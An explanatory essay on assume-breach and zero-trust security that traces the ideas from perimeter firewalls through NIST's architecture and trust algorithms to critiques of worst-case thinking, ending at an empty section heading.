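# Assume-breach and zero trust: worst-case assumptions and proportionate defence

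## What assume-breach replaced, and where it came from

Assume breach is a stance in computer security in which engineers design and operate a system as if an attacker already had a foothold inside it. Zero trust is the principle that no user, device or program should be trusted just because of where it is or who owns it, so the system must check every request for access. Companies and governments began adopting the two ideas together around 2010. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for federal agencies, set out both in *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, August 2020). A zero-trust architecture is an organisation's plan of the components and policies it will use to apply zero trust.

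The approach they displaced is perimeter defence, which means guarding the boundary of a network and trusting what is inside it.

### One office, one stolen password

An accountancy firm with 150 staff in one building might keep its desktops, file server, payroll system and client database on one internal network. A firewall, a device that filters traffic by rule, sits between that network and the internet and blocks connections that outsiders try to open. Any machine behind the firewall can connect to any other, and a few servers require no password because only staff can reach them. People working from home use a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel that connects a laptop to the internal network as if it were in the office.

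This was a reasonable design for its day. In his lecture *Firewalls*, Steven Bellovin, who wrote an early book on the subject, recalls that in the mid-1990s laptops were rare, Wi-Fi did not exist, people dialled in by modem to read their email, and few companies had links to one another over the internet. A company's network therefore had a recognisable inside. NIST published an introduction to internet firewalls, *Keeping Your Site Comfortably Secure*, in 1994, and described their shortcomings 26 years later.

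An attacker emails a bookkeeper a link to a fake login page, and she types in her password. The attacker uses it to log in to the VPN as her, so the firewall no longer keeps the attacker out. On a shared drive, the attacker finds a backup script containing the password for the backup account, which can read every server. One of the servers has an administrator's credentials stored on it, and the attacker uses them to copy the client database.

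Lateral movement is the security term for this progress from the first compromised machine or account to others. A component's blast radius is everything an attacker can reach or damage after compromising it, and here the blast radius of a bookkeeper's account is most of the firm. Dwell time is the time between the attacker's entry and its detection. According to Rose and colleagues, lateral movement is "unhindered" once an attacker is through the perimeter. That is a little strong for most real networks, where some servers require their own passwords, but the script on the shared drive shows how little protection those passwords may give. Microsoft describes passwords and keys left in program code as a high-risk, systemic problem, and reports that its in-house attackers use them to get from one system to the next.

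### Threat models, proportion and the worst case

A threat model describes the attackers a defence is meant to stop, including their abilities and aims. The accountancy firm's threat model, even if nobody wrote it down, was strangers on the internet with no accomplice inside and no valid password. The firewall worked against those attackers, but the model did not cover someone impersonating the bookkeeper.

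Proportionate defence means spending on protection according to the likelihood and cost of attacks by realistic attackers. Early guidance on firewalls applied this principle by comparing the price of a gateway machine and the inconvenience to staff with the cost of cleaning up after break-ins. Under that guidance, a university might sensibly decide against a machine that a company would buy.

A worst-case assumption treats some property of the attacker as being as dangerous as possible, without estimating how likely that is. Cryptographers routinely work this way, and their standard attacker comes from Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao's *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983). Dolev and Yao imagined a saboteur who can obtain, alter or replay any message that passes through the network, and who is also a legitimate user able to start conversations with anyone.

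One of their examples shows what such an attacker can do without breaking any cipher. In it, enc(M, Bob) is a message M encrypted so that only Bob can read it. Alice sends Bob her name, enc(M, Bob), and his name. Bob decrypts M, encrypts it again for the named sender, and returns enc(M, Alice) as a receipt. The saboteur, Zed, intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with his own and passes it on. Bob follows the rules and returns enc(M, Zed), which Zed decrypts to read M.

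The repair puts the sender's name inside the encryption, where Zed cannot change it, so that Bob can notice the mismatch. Dolev and Yao prove that this version withstands anything Zed does. They also show that adding a second layer of encryption breaks the protocol again, even though it looks safer. Zed captures Bob's reply, opens two conversations with Alice, and gets her to remove the layers for him.

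Assuming an extreme attacker makes a proof of security possible. For one simple family of protocols, Dolev and Yao reduce security to two conditions that a computer can check. The messages between two users must carry at least one layer of encryption under one of their keys, and neither user, in composing a reply, may apply their own decryption without also applying their own encryption. Bob's receipt fails the second condition because he removes his own layer of encryption and adds only the other party's.

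Some of the attacks work only if Alice happens to start another conversation with Bob at a convenient moment. The two authors write that this "may or may not happen", but they count the protocol as broken anyway because they care about the "worst-case possibility". They don't try to estimate how often Alice writes to Bob.

Yet Dolev and Yao make worst-case assumptions only about the network. Their model assumes that the encryption is unbreakable, that the directory of public keys is safe from tampering, and that each private key is known only to its owner. Zed controls the whole network but nothing belonging to Alice or Bob. The attacker at the accountancy firm, by contrast, could impersonate somebody without any control over the network. Assume breach extends the worst-case assumption to the machines and accounts at either end, which Dolev and Yao treated as honest.

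### From the soft centre to zero trust

The people who built the first corporate gateways knew they were leaving the machines inside undefended. Bill Cheswick, who looked after one at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described the arrangement in *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway* (Cheswick, 1990) as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". Around the time the Internet Worm, a self-spreading program, ran through the internet in 1988, a sweep of 1,300 machines inside Bell Labs found that over 300 had at least one known security hole. The gateway kept the worm out, but luck helped. The company had a second, unguarded link to the outside, and the few machines configured to use it went down before the worm could cross.

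Cheswick's replacement used two machines. The outer one faced the internet and held nothing vital or secret, because he assumed that somebody might defeat it in ways he had not foreseen. The inner one offered the outer one only three services: mail delivery to approved machines, logins that had passed a challenge from a hand-held authenticator, and a log. An intruder who took complete control of the outer machine, and even ran a new operating-system kernel on it, would still be limited to those three services. Cheswick was assuming breach, though only of the outer machine, some twenty years before the phrase became a programme. He conceded that an intruder who subverted both machines could attack the rest, whose main protection was a periodic scan for holes.

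The next push came from customers. In January 2004 a group of corporate security chiefs, led by David Lacey of Britain's Royal Mail, founded the Jericho Forum to argue that the boundary was dissolving whether or not anyone attacked it, a change they called de-perimeterisation. Business partners, suppliers and travelling staff needed access to company networks, so the forum wanted companies to rely on encryption and authentication close to the systems and data themselves. Rose and colleagues list the forum among the forerunners of zero trust, along with "black core", a US Defense Department strategy that also shifted the focus from the perimeter to the security of individual transactions.

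The Jericho argument does not depend on there being an intruder. A firm that stores its records in another company's data centre cannot keep them inside its own network perimeter, even if nobody wants to attack it. The NIST document still describes zero trust as a response to remote users, employees' own devices and cloud services. A good part of the case for the design therefore rests on where the computers are, and can be judged separately from any estimate of the attacker.

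The claim about attackers developed elsewhere. Microsoft dates its "Assume Breach" strategy to 2009, but most customers were unaware of the work when Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014) announced a white paper about it. Under the strategy, the company's staff must treat all applications, services, identities and networks, internal and external, as insecure and already compromised. Microsoft maintains that it adopted the strategy because its engineers had seen intruders get into many other organisations that were trying hard to keep them out, and not because of a breach of its own.

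In practice, Microsoft ran the strategy as a continuous war game. A red team of full-time employees attacked the live production systems with the methods of real intruders, without warning the engineers who ran them. Customers' data were off limits. A blue team had to detect the attack and remove the attackers, without knowing whether an alarm came from colleagues or criminals. iTnews' *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure* reported how John Walton, a security manager for Office 365, described the scoring at a conference in Sydney. The red team measured its "mean time to pwnage", roughly how long it took to get hold of the secrets. The blue team tried to shorten the time to detection and recovery, and a recovery that took months counted as failure. If the blue team noticed nothing for long enough, the red team deliberately set off an alarm. Afterwards the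 two teams compared lists of attacks, and any that only the red team had listed were repaired first. In 2016 Microsoft added a green team to remove whole classes of weakness, such as passwords in program code.

The case for the programme was also about money. Walton said that his group had been spending most of its budget on preventing breaches and that he had needed to think about responding to them. Shinder (2016), in *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, likewise suggested that customers consider moving resources towards detection and response for their high-value assets. How far to move them was less clear. Describing the blue team's exercises, Walton told his audience, "We're assuming breach, so we're not trying to prevent it." Shinder, in *Lessons Learned*, advised everyone to continue with prevention while assuming that a breach was "extant or imminent". Shinder's advice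 is the company's settled position, and critics of the doctrine have to answer it.

The phrase "zero trust" reached the public on 14 September 2010, in *No More Chewy Centers*, a report for clients of the research firm Forrester. Forrester's *A Look Back At Zero Trust* dates the concept to 2009, while *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025), from ISC2, the professional association for security staff, counts from the published report. Kindervag (2010) repeated the old comparison of a network to a sweet with a hard shell and a soft centre, this time an M&M, and declared that model of security finished. An endnote credits earlier work by the Jericho Forum.

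John Kindervag's main example was a help-desk worker named Philip Cummings. In 1999 and 2000 Cummings worked for a company that supplied software to the three big American credit bureaus, so he had the passwords of the bureaus' customers. A crime syndicate offered him $60 for each credit report. He set up a laptop that kept downloading reports for his partners until 2002, two years after he left the job. About 30,000 people had their identities stolen, at a direct cost of at least $2.7 million. The bureaus never noticed, and the scheme was found by one of their customers, Ford Motor Credit, while checking its bills.

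Kindervag drew three rules from this: secure access to every resource regardless of location; give each user or program only the access its task needs (least privilege); and inspect and log all traffic, both inside and outside the network. Staff should treat all traffic as a threat until they have verified it.

He had two reasons. The first is empirical. Cummings existed, organised crime was recruiting people like him, and the report lists 26 incidents involving malicious insiders from the first half of 2010. The list shows that such incidents happen, but not how often they happen to a typical company, because nobody counted the companies that had none. Several entries also give the number of people affected as zero. The second reason is conceptual and doesn't depend on how common these incidents are. A packet of data carries only claims about its sender, and anyone can forge an address or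 extract a password, so it makes no sense to speak of trusting traffic from one side of a box more than traffic from the other.

Three months later, in December 2010, Debora Plunkett of the US National Security Agency (NSA) told a forum that "there's no such thing as 'secure' any more," Fox News reported. Plunkett, who headed the branch that protects the government's most sensitive networks, said that the most sophisticated adversaries would go unnoticed and that her agency had to build its systems on the assumption that they would get in. Mike McConnell, a former NSA director, went further at the same event, saying that an outside inspection of major computer systems had found that adversaries had penetrated every important one.

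Both speakers' claims need some discounting. McConnell by then ran the intelligence business of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, and the report of his remarks does not identify the inspection. Plunkett was speaking about networks that, by the Pentagon's count, more than 100 foreign intelligence organisations were trying to enter. "Adversaries will get in" was a fair estimate for those networks, but not necessarily for an accountancy firm's. The practical difficulty was also clear immediately. Securosis' *NSA Assumes Security Is Compromised*, a security analyst's reaction, praised the approach but called the prospect of implementing it frightening, because it was unclear how anyone would recognise altered program code, or know how much dividing up the network had helped, without knowing how far the intruder had gone.

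Google is the best-known example of a large company that showed it could work without a privileged internal network. In 2009 it was a target of Operation Aurora, a sophisticated intrusion campaign, and the project website, *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, traces the redesign, named BeyondCorp, to that attack. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) argues that an attacker who breaches the perimeter has fairly easy access to the privileged intranet, and that mobile and cloud computing make the perimeter harder to hold. Google responded by eliminating its privileged intranet and moving its corporate applications onto the public internet.

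Working from a Google office then gave an employee no more access than working from a café. Each company device carried a digital certificate that tied it to an inventory. One program used the device's condition to judge how far to trust it, and another combined that judgement with the user's identity to allow or refuse access to each application. Engineers call the components that decide and administer access the control plane. The bookkeeper's password alone would have been useless against such a system, because the attacker's laptop was not in the inventory. An attacker who had also taken over her laptop would have been harder to stop.

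### A premise and a design

By the time NIST published its document, writers had long been using "assume breach" and "zero trust" almost interchangeably. But assume breach is a premise, that the attacker is already inside, while zero trust is one of several designs that could follow from it. The first conclusions Microsoft drew from the premise were mostly about people and drills: hire attackers, rehearse the response, measure the time to recovery. A company could do all of that on a network with few internal defences. It could also adopt zero trust purely because its staff work from home, with no opinion about intruders, as the Jericho Forum's reasoning would allow. Usually, though, the premise leads to the design, because if an attacker may already be on the network, being on it can't count as a credential.

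Rose and colleagues write that zero-trust models assume that "an attacker is present in the environment" and that an organisation's own network is no more trustworthy than any other. They attach no probability to this and make no exception for small or uninteresting organisations, so it has the form of a worst-case assumption. On the same page, they also use the language of proportionate defence. They tell organisations to analyse the risks to their assets and business functions continually and to choose protections that reduce those risks. They call the whole thing a managed risk approach, and they expect most organisations to combine zero trust with perimeter defence.

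So a security chief who follows the document has to assume an intruder is already present, then weigh likelihood and cost to decide how to respond. Does that assumption contradict proportionate defence or refine it?

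## How a zero-trust architecture decides on a request

Once engineers build the assumption of breach into a system, being on the network no longer counts as a credential. The system therefore needs better evidence about each request, and gathering it involves a good deal of estimating.

### The premise and the definition

In their February 2020 draft, Rose and colleagues assumed an attacker was "on the network". In the final text, six months later, they changed this to "in the environment", which is broad enough to cover cloud services and applications as well as cables and switches.

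Every device should operate as if an attacker were present on the organisation's own network, so it should authenticate all connections and encrypt all traffic. Staff working elsewhere should assume that the local network is hostile, and their devices should operate as if somebody were monitoring the traffic and perhaps altering it. An attacker on the organisation's network is close to Dolev and Yao's saboteur, and the first remedy is still cryptography.

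The working definition describes zero trust as a collection of ideas for reducing uncertainty in access decisions. Each decision should be accurate, apply to a single request and grant the least privilege the task needs, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". An organisation therefore has to make decisions that would be sound if an intruder were present, even if it hasn't found one and doesn't believe there is one. Rose and colleagues admit that nobody can eliminate the uncertainty, so some requests will get the wrong answer.

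### Seven tenets

Rose and colleagues expand the definition into seven tenets, which they call an ideal that an organisation may not reach in full.

Two of the tenets set the scope. All data sources and computing services count as resources to protect, and an organisation may include an employee's own phone if the phone can access company data. All communication, including requests for access, must meet the same security requirements wherever it starts.

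Three more govern the decision itself:

- The organisation grants access to one resource for one session, with the least privileges that will do the job. Permission to use the payroll system does not carry over to the client database.
- A policy settles each request using current facts about the user, the program and the device. It may also take account of past behaviour, the time of day and reports of attacks in progress.
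- Authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorisation (establishing what they may do) come before access, and the system repeats them during the session when the policy calls for it, for instance after a set time or when the user does something unusual.

The last two are about information. The organisation monitors the condition of every device it owns or allows to connect, and may refuse a device with a known vulnerability. It also collects as much information as it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve the policy.

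People often shorten this to "never trust, always verify", which is stricter than what Rose and colleagues wrote. They accept a requester who was checked "sometime recently", and they want repeated checks to balance security against availability, usability and cost. In *Zero-Trust Cyber Resilience*, a theoretical work, Ge and Zhu (2023) propose "never trust, verify strategically" instead, because constant checking at maximum strength slows a system down.

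Rose and colleagues also don't apply the tenets to public websites, because a company can't inspect a stranger's computer before showing it a home page.

### The airport terminal

An implicit trust zone is an area where everything keeps the level of trust it received at the last checkpoint. Rose and colleagues use the example of an airport boarding area. Passengers go through security screening once and then mix with airport employees and aircrew, and everyone there is considered trusted. The screeners can't apply any further rules to passengers who have passed them, so anything they miss gets into the boarding area.

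At the accountancy firm, the VPN login was like an airport security checkpoint, and the whole internal network was the terminal behind it. Zero trust moves the checkpoint closer to what it protects and makes the area behind it as small as possible. An airport that did this would screen passengers at the door of each aircraft. A missed weapon would then threaten one cabin instead of a terminal, but the airport would need a checkpoint for every aircraft that was boarding.

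The zone shrinks but does not disappear, because a database behind its own gateway still depends on that gateway to keep the wrong people out. "Zero" therefore understates how much trust remains in the finished system.

### One request, step by step

Three components handle a request. The policy enforcement point sits between the user and the resource and opens, monitors and closes the connection. The policy engine decides whether to allow access. The policy administrator carries out the decision by sending commands to the enforcement point, and it creates any temporary credential the session needs. Some products combine the engine and the administrator in one service.

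In one common arrangement, the enforcement point has two halves: an agent, which is a small program on each company laptop, and a gateway directly in front of each resource. The resource communicates only with its gateway. When a personnel officer opens the staff database, the following happens:

1. The agent on her laptop picks up the request and forwards it to the policy administrator.
2. The policy administrator passes it to the policy engine.
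3. The policy engine weighs the request against the organisation's rules and its information about her and the laptop, then logs its decision.
4. If the decision is yes, the policy administrator sets up a channel between the agent and the gateway. It may send them a network address, a port number (which identifies the service to connect to) and a temporary encryption key.
5. The agent and the gateway connect, and encrypted data begins to flow.
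6. The connection closes when she finishes. The policy administrator can also cut it off earlier, for example after a time-out or a failed attempt to authenticate again.

The commands that set up the channel travel on the control plane, which is logically separate from the data plane that carries the officer's work. Her laptop has no path to the database until the fourth step. The database doesn't accept arbitrary connections, and an intruder who scans the network may not find it.

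The policy engine receives most of the information. The request includes details of the laptop's operating system, software and missing updates. A user directory holds each person's identity and privileges. Rose and colleagues want administrators to assign these privileges individually instead of giving everyone in a role the same ones. A device inventory lets the engine compare the laptop's expected condition with its observed one. Each resource has its own minimum requirements, such as a second proof of identity or a ban on connections from abroad. Outside services report recently discovered flaws and attacks, and the organisation's logs record past activity.

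The other two components need much less information. The policy administrator uses the engine's decision and the details of the two ends it has to connect, and the enforcement point follows the administrator's commands. An attacker who took over the engine or the administrator could therefore approve almost anything, and Rose and colleagues put this first among the threats to the design.

Deciding on a request is harder than the three-box diagram suggests. NIST's *Architecture and Builds*, a later supplement, cautions that the systems feeding the policy engine are often complex infrastructures, although on paper they look like plug-ins that respond in real time. It also describes continuous access evaluation, in which the system keeps checking the user's identity and permissions throughout a session. The system can require a second proof of identity when something looks suspicious, and avoid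 interrupting users when the risk is low.

These decisions depend on good records. If the inventory omits a laptop or the directory is out of date, the engine usually denies access to someone who should have it, according to Rose and colleagues. They therefore tell organisations to survey their users, devices and working processes before deploying anything.

### Three ways to build it

Organisations can build a zero-trust architecture in three main ways, which differ in where they put most of the control. Rose and colleagues expect a full solution to include elements of all three.

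Identity-based control, also called enhanced identity governance, bases access on the user's identity. Any device may join the network, but only users with the right privileges can access each resource. This suits a company that rents its software from cloud providers, because it often cannot install its own gateways on their premises. The drawback is that an intruder with a network connection can still explore the network or flood other machines with traffic. NIST's engineers began their own laboratory builds with this approach because the other approaches need its identity controls.

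Micro-segmentation divides the network into many sections, each holding one resource or a few related ones behind a gateway or firewall. Software on individual machines can do the same job. An intruder who takes over a server in one section must pass another check to reach the next. The gateways have to adapt as threats and working patterns change, and Rose and colleagues call older, simpler firewalls a "very poor choice" because they take so much effort to administer.

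A software-defined perimeter creates the route on demand. The policy administrator acts as a network controller and sets up a secure channel between one user and one resource after each approval. The agent and gateway in the personnel officer's example usually work this way.

NIST's *ZTA Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications in Multi-Location Environments* (2023) describes a shift from controls based on network details, such as internet addresses, to ones based on identity. An address is easy to forge, as Kindervag pointed out, and it changes whenever a program moves to another data centre. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* gives worked examples of designs that readers can copy.

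An organisation may have to compromise if a legacy database can't work with a gateway of its own. It then puts one gateway in front of a whole data centre, and everything behind that gateway becomes a single implicit trust zone again. Contractors who refuse to install an agent can use a web portal instead, but then the organisation can examine their laptops only while they are connected.

The laptop is a weak point even with an agent installed, since an attacker may control the laptop itself. One variation runs approved applications in sealed compartments, and the enforcement point refuses requests from anything else on the device. This may protect the applications from an infected laptop, but the organisation has to maintain and secure every compartment.

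### The trust algorithm

The policy engine uses a trust algorithm to decide on each request. Rose and colleagues distinguish two ways of combining the evidence and two ways of treating a user's history.

A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition the organisation has set for that resource. A score-based algorithm adds up weighted evidence and compares the total with a threshold. In a hypothetical scheme, an organisation gives 40 points for a correct login, 30 for a healthy device, 20 for a familiar location and 10 for normal working hours. Payroll requires 80 points and the canteen menu requires 40. An officer who logs in correctly from a healthy laptop at midnight in an unfamiliar city scores 70. She can read the menu, but the engine denies her access to payroll, or perhaps lets her view it without making changes.

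Scores are more flexible, but somebody has to choose the weights. In some products the weighting is proprietary, so the customer may not know exactly why the engine refused a request.

Whether an algorithm considers history matters more for catching an intruder. A singular algorithm judges each request alone. This is faster, but an attacker who does only what the stolen account is allowed to do can go unnoticed. A contextual algorithm also considers the account's recent behaviour. Rose and colleagues describe a personnel employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day. If the account suddenly opens more than 100, a contextual algorithm may send an alert, even though each request was proper on its own. A request in the middle of the night may also raise an alert or lead the system to require stronger proof of identity.

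Ge and Zhu turn the score into a probability. Their trust score is the probability that a user or device is not an adversary, and the system revises it with Bayes' rule whenever it sees new evidence. With only two possibilities, legitimate user or intruder, the rule is:

new score = (T × L) / (T × L + (1 − T) × A)

T is the current score. L is the probability of seeing this evidence if the user is legitimate, and A is the probability of seeing it if the user is an intruder. The evidence can include the user's behaviour and an alarm from a monitoring tool.

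Here is an example, again with invented numbers. An intruder controls one of a company's 100 accounts, but nobody knows which, so each account starts with a score of 0.99. One account opens more than 100 records in a day, which 1% of legitimate users and 50% of intruders would do. Its score falls to 0.66. Then a monitoring tool raises an alarm, as it does for 5% of legitimate users and 60% of intruders who behave this way. The score drops to 0.14, and most organisations would want to suspend the account.

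If a company has 10,000 accounts and, as before, one intruder, each account starts with a score of 0.9999. After the same behaviour and the same alarm, the score is still about 0.94. Suspending every account with that score would mostly lock out honest staff.

Both companies assume that an attacker is present, yet they reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. That assumption isn't enough to decide a request, because the calculation also needs an estimate of how many accounts the attacker holds. If a company assumed the worst about every account, T would be zero and no amount of good behaviour could raise it, so the engine would refuse everyone. An engine that scores requests this way can assume the worst about the network, but it has to estimate how likely a particular user is to be hostile.

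NIST's text does not require the score to be a probability. A list of fixed criteria avoids the calculation, but whoever writes the list still has to decide which signs of trouble justify refusing a request. Ge and Zhu report that in a simulated attack on an industrial plant, Bayesian updating corrected a defender's mistaken initial belief about a user. The simulated defender had a model of the possible attackers and their moves, whereas a real company would have to guess L and A from its own logs and other organisations' breaches.

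Rose and colleagues expect these settings to need a tuning phase, in which the engine refuses requests it should approve and administrators adjust the rules. They suggest running a new system in reporting-only mode at first. The engine still blocks requests with obvious problems, such as a failed second proof of identity, but it grants most requests and logs them so that staff can learn what normal activity looks like. An intruder who is already inside during this period is also treated leniently, and staff may count the intruder's activity as normal.

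### A stolen laptop

The numbers in this example are also invented. A personnel officer is working in a café when a thief snatches her laptop, open and logged in. The laptop has a valid device certificate and a live session, so the thief doesn't need her password yet.

Suppose first that her employer has a flat network (one with no internal barriers) of 2,000 machines. The thief can use the laptop's VPN connection to try to connect to any of them, but won't automatically control them, since many will require a password and most will be up to date. If one in 50 has a flaw the thief can exploit, that is still 40 machines, and the thief needs only one that stores an administrator's credentials. The blast radius could then be the entire network, much as it was at the accountancy firm.

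Under zero trust, the same officer's account is allowed to reach 12 services, including the staff database, email, her calendar and a document store. When the thief tries to open the client database, the policy engine refuses because the officer has no permission to use it. The blast radius, counting both machines and services, has fallen from 2,000 to 12.

The count exaggerates the gain, because the 12 services were chosen because a personnel officer needs them, and one of them holds every employee's home address and bank details. Least privilege can't remove access that the job requires, so a thief who wanted those records is no worse off. In their passage on stolen credentials, Rose and colleagues concede that an attacker with a personnel employee's credentials and company device may still be able to open the employee database.

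The thief has limited time, however. When the session times out, the system asks for a second proof of identity, which is on the officer's phone. Once she reports the theft, the company can cancel the laptop's certificate and close its connections.

An intruder who infects the laptop instead of stealing it has far longer, because the officer keeps supplying fresh proof of identity. Suppose she opens 25 records a day and the alert sounds above 100. The intruder can take another 70 a day without triggering it. At 350 records per working week, copying the records of all 1,750 employees in a company would take five weeks. A better contextual algorithm might detect that her daily total had nearly quadrupled, but the intruder could try to avoid this by taking only ten a day.

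Ge and Zhu trace a similar intrusion with stolen credentials. They argue that an intruder who gets past a traditional perimeter meets few obstacles before reaching the target. Under zero trust, each request has to pass three tests: "Who you are?", "Where can you go?" and "How to get there?" The snatched laptop passes the first until the session times out. The second limits it to 12 services. The third, micro-segmentation, would help if the thief used a flaw in one of those services to take over its server, because the server would have only limited connections of its own. Ge and Zhu use reasoning and diagrams to show where the obstacles are, but they don't measure how often intruders get past them.

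The thief can avoid these obstacles by using the officer's email to ask the payroll department to change an employee's bank account, or to send an infected attachment to an administrator who has no reason to doubt a colleague. The policy engine would allow these emails because a personnel officer is permitted to use email. Rose and colleagues write that a properly developed and implemented zero-trust system "should prevent" an account from reaching resources outside its normal range. A few lines later, they write less carefully that zero trust "prevents" compromised accounts from moving laterally through the network. Even the more careful claim doesn't rule out an attack through the administrator's inbox, because emailing a colleague is within the account's normal range.

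They also expect attackers to adapt. If a stolen account gives access only to what its owner needs, attackers will concentrate on the people who have access to what they want. For a thief after money, a clerk who can approve payments may be as valuable as an administrator. On the flat network, the personnel officer's laptop was one of many possible ways in. With zero trust, hers is one of the few accounts with access to the staff records, so anyone who wants them has a reason to target her.

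## The case that assume-breach abandons proportionate defence

The policy engine checks the personnel officer every working day, although on almost all of those days nobody has stolen her laptop. Her employer loses staff time to extra logins, mistaken refusals and administration whether or not there is an intruder. The case that assume-breach has abandoned proportionate defence begins with that loss. Its best arguments come from Cormac Herley on security advice for the public, James Mickens on the attackers that security researchers imagine, and Bruce Schneier on the fear of terrorism. None of the three texts discussed first mentions assume-breach or zero trust, so applying their arguments to the doctrine is an extrapolation.

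### A minute a day

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, defended people who ignore security advice. A researcher at Microsoft, he argued that they are behaving rationally. Advice costs everybody some effort every day, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims that year. He proposed that advice does more good than harm only if

∆Cost < ∆p × H

∆Cost is the yearly effort the advice adds for each user, ∆p is the reduction in a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim, and H is the harm a victim suffers.

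His main example was phishing, the use of fake websites to steal passwords. About 0.37% of users fell for it each year, and he supposed that each victim lost ten hours clearing up, an average of 2.22 minutes a year per user. Security experts were telling everyone to read web addresses carefully. If that took a minute a day, it would take each user 365 minutes a year, 164 times as much time as it would save even if it stopped every attack. He valued the time of America's 180 million online adults at twice the minimum wage, so the advice would cost $15.9 billion a year and the clearing up $96 million.

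Herley thought experts made this mistake because they looked at the worst case. They described the harm to a victim, while users responded to the average harm across all users, which for phishing is about 270 times smaller. He also looked for but found no evidence that a browser's warning about a faulty website certificate had ever saved anyone from harm.

These sums cover only consumers, whose banks usually refunded stolen money. H is far larger when a bookkeeper gives away her password, because that can expose every client of her firm. Herley also called worst-case analysis "a necessary tool in analyzing systems and protocols". He objected to using it to decide what to ask of people.

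### Ordinary criminals and the Mossad

Mickens (2014), also at Microsoft, made a related complaint humorously in *This World of Ours*. He compared the threat models in security papers to soap-opera scripts full of conspiracies. His own threat model divides attackers into the Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence service) and everyone else.

In a table of remedies, he recommends a strong password to keep a former partner out of your email. For organised criminals, he adds the sense not to click on advertisements for herbal Viagra. He jokingly suggests magical amulets against the Mossad, or faking your own death and moving into a submarine, and warns that you will lose anyway. His serious point is that elaborate defences are unnecessary against ordinary criminals and useless against an intelligence agency. He wants researchers to work instead on helping people make passwords they can remember.

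### Acting as if it were certain

*Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (Schneier, 2010) defines worst-case thinking as imagining the worst possible outcome and then "acting as if it were a certainty". The essay's examples are airport security, nuclear power and the invasion of Iraq. CNN published it in May 2010, four months before Kindervag's report on zero trust.

He had four objections to worst-case thinking. People who reason this way weigh the danger but ignore the drawbacks of avoiding it. They expect anyone who wants to act to prove first that the worst case is impossible. The same reasoning can justify opposite policies. For example, a nuclear plant might melt down, but without one the country might run out of power and collapse. And ignorance strengthens the argument, because the less people know, the more they can imagine. He called the habit "possibilistic thinking", as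 opposed to thinking in probabilities, and wanted whoever proposes a change to justify it over the status quo.

In *Nightmare Scenario*, Evans (2012) took up the argument and gave the "1% doctrine" attributed to former US vice president Dick Cheney as one of the clearest examples. Under that doctrine, officials would respond to a 1% chance of a terrorist catastrophe as if it were a certainty.

### A stipulation in place of an estimate

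Assume breach seems to closely fit Schneier's definition because it doesn't include a probability. If the accountancy firm's 150 staff each spend an extra minute a day on security checks, over 220 working days a year, the checks take 550 hours, or $22,000 at $40 an hour. If a breach would cost the firm $500,000 and the chance of one is 3% a year, the average annual loss is $15,000. The checks would therefore cost more than they saved even if they stopped every breach.

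If the firm instead treats a breach as certain, a check that stops only one breach in 20 appears to be worth $25,000 a year and therefore worth buying. These figures are invented, but any firm that used the assumption to set its budget as well as its design would make the same error. It would also never have a reason to stop, because after dividing the network into 50 sections, it could assume an intruder in each one and divide them again.

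The immediate reply is that a security team can assume a breach when designing defences without using that assumption to set the budget. An engineer can ask what an intruder could reach from the bookkeeper's laptop without believing that one is there, and the manager can then ask how much to spend on reducing that access. Rose and colleagues separate the two questions and want protections chosen by continual analysis of risk, so the charge fails against their document. It does hold against any security chief who answers "why should we pay for this?" with "because we assume breach", since the assumption gives no estimate of how often the protection will be needed.

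Schneier's point about opposite policies also applies to the design itself. An engineer who assumes the intruder is on a laptop has a reason to send every request through a policy engine, but if she assumes the intruder has taken over the policy engine, she has a reason not to give one component so much power. To choose between these designs, she needs some view of which intrusion is more likely.

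### Advice for a spy agency, given to everyone

In December 2010, Plunkett assumed that adversaries would get into some of the most sought-after networks in the world. The same month, Rash (2010) wrote in a trade magazine article, *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, that most companies with sensitive information should assume the same. He did not ask whether those companies faced the NSA's enemies, and most of them would belong in one of the rows of Mickens's table that call for simpler defences.

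Microsoft and Google, which also took up the idea early, are hardly ordinary targets either, but smaller organisations followed. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported on Espresso Translations, a firm that adopted zero trust and had to put security programs on the computers of 14 freelance linguists. Mickens had mocked researchers who write "assume that a public key cryptosystem exists", because somebody must issue the keys, keep track of them and cancel the bad ones. A company that owns its laptops can impose such measures on them, but the translation firm had to manage computers that belonged to other people.

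Defenders of the doctrine reply that firms are bad at judging who will attack them. Illumio's *The Zero Trust Mistake Hiding Inside Every Perfect Plan* gives the example of SolarWinds, a software company whose product intruders used to get into its customers' networks. Its security chief, Tim Brown, had warned the board years earlier that a large breach would threaten the business. The board saw no reason to think that a state would attack a company of that size, but one did. Illumio has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells products for dividing up networks. One failure also doesn't show how often such judgements fail, since boards that dismissed the same warning and were never attacked go unreported. Still, SolarWinds shows that a small firm can matter to a large attacker because of whom it supplies, which Mickens's two categories leave out.

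A better reply is that assume breach is a reasonable way to design against ordinary criminals as well as intelligence agencies. The attacker at the accountancy firm was an ordinary criminal with a stolen password. Mickens would give the bookkeeper a strong password and tell her to be careful. If one of 150 people is careless once, a firm that relies on this advice alone has nothing else to stop the criminal.

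Rash's recommendations were mostly modest. He noted that Chelsea Manning, the soldier who leaked American diplomatic messages, could read messages about Russia while stationed in Iraq, because nobody had limited access to what each person's job required. He told businesses not to keep customers' card numbers on their public web server. A small firm can do that without believing that spies are interested in it. So spy agencies are not the only organisations that need the premise, but the objection to giving every firm a spy agency's set of controls still stands. How many of those controls a firm should adopt depends partly on how often similar firms are broken into.

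### Checks on everyone, every day

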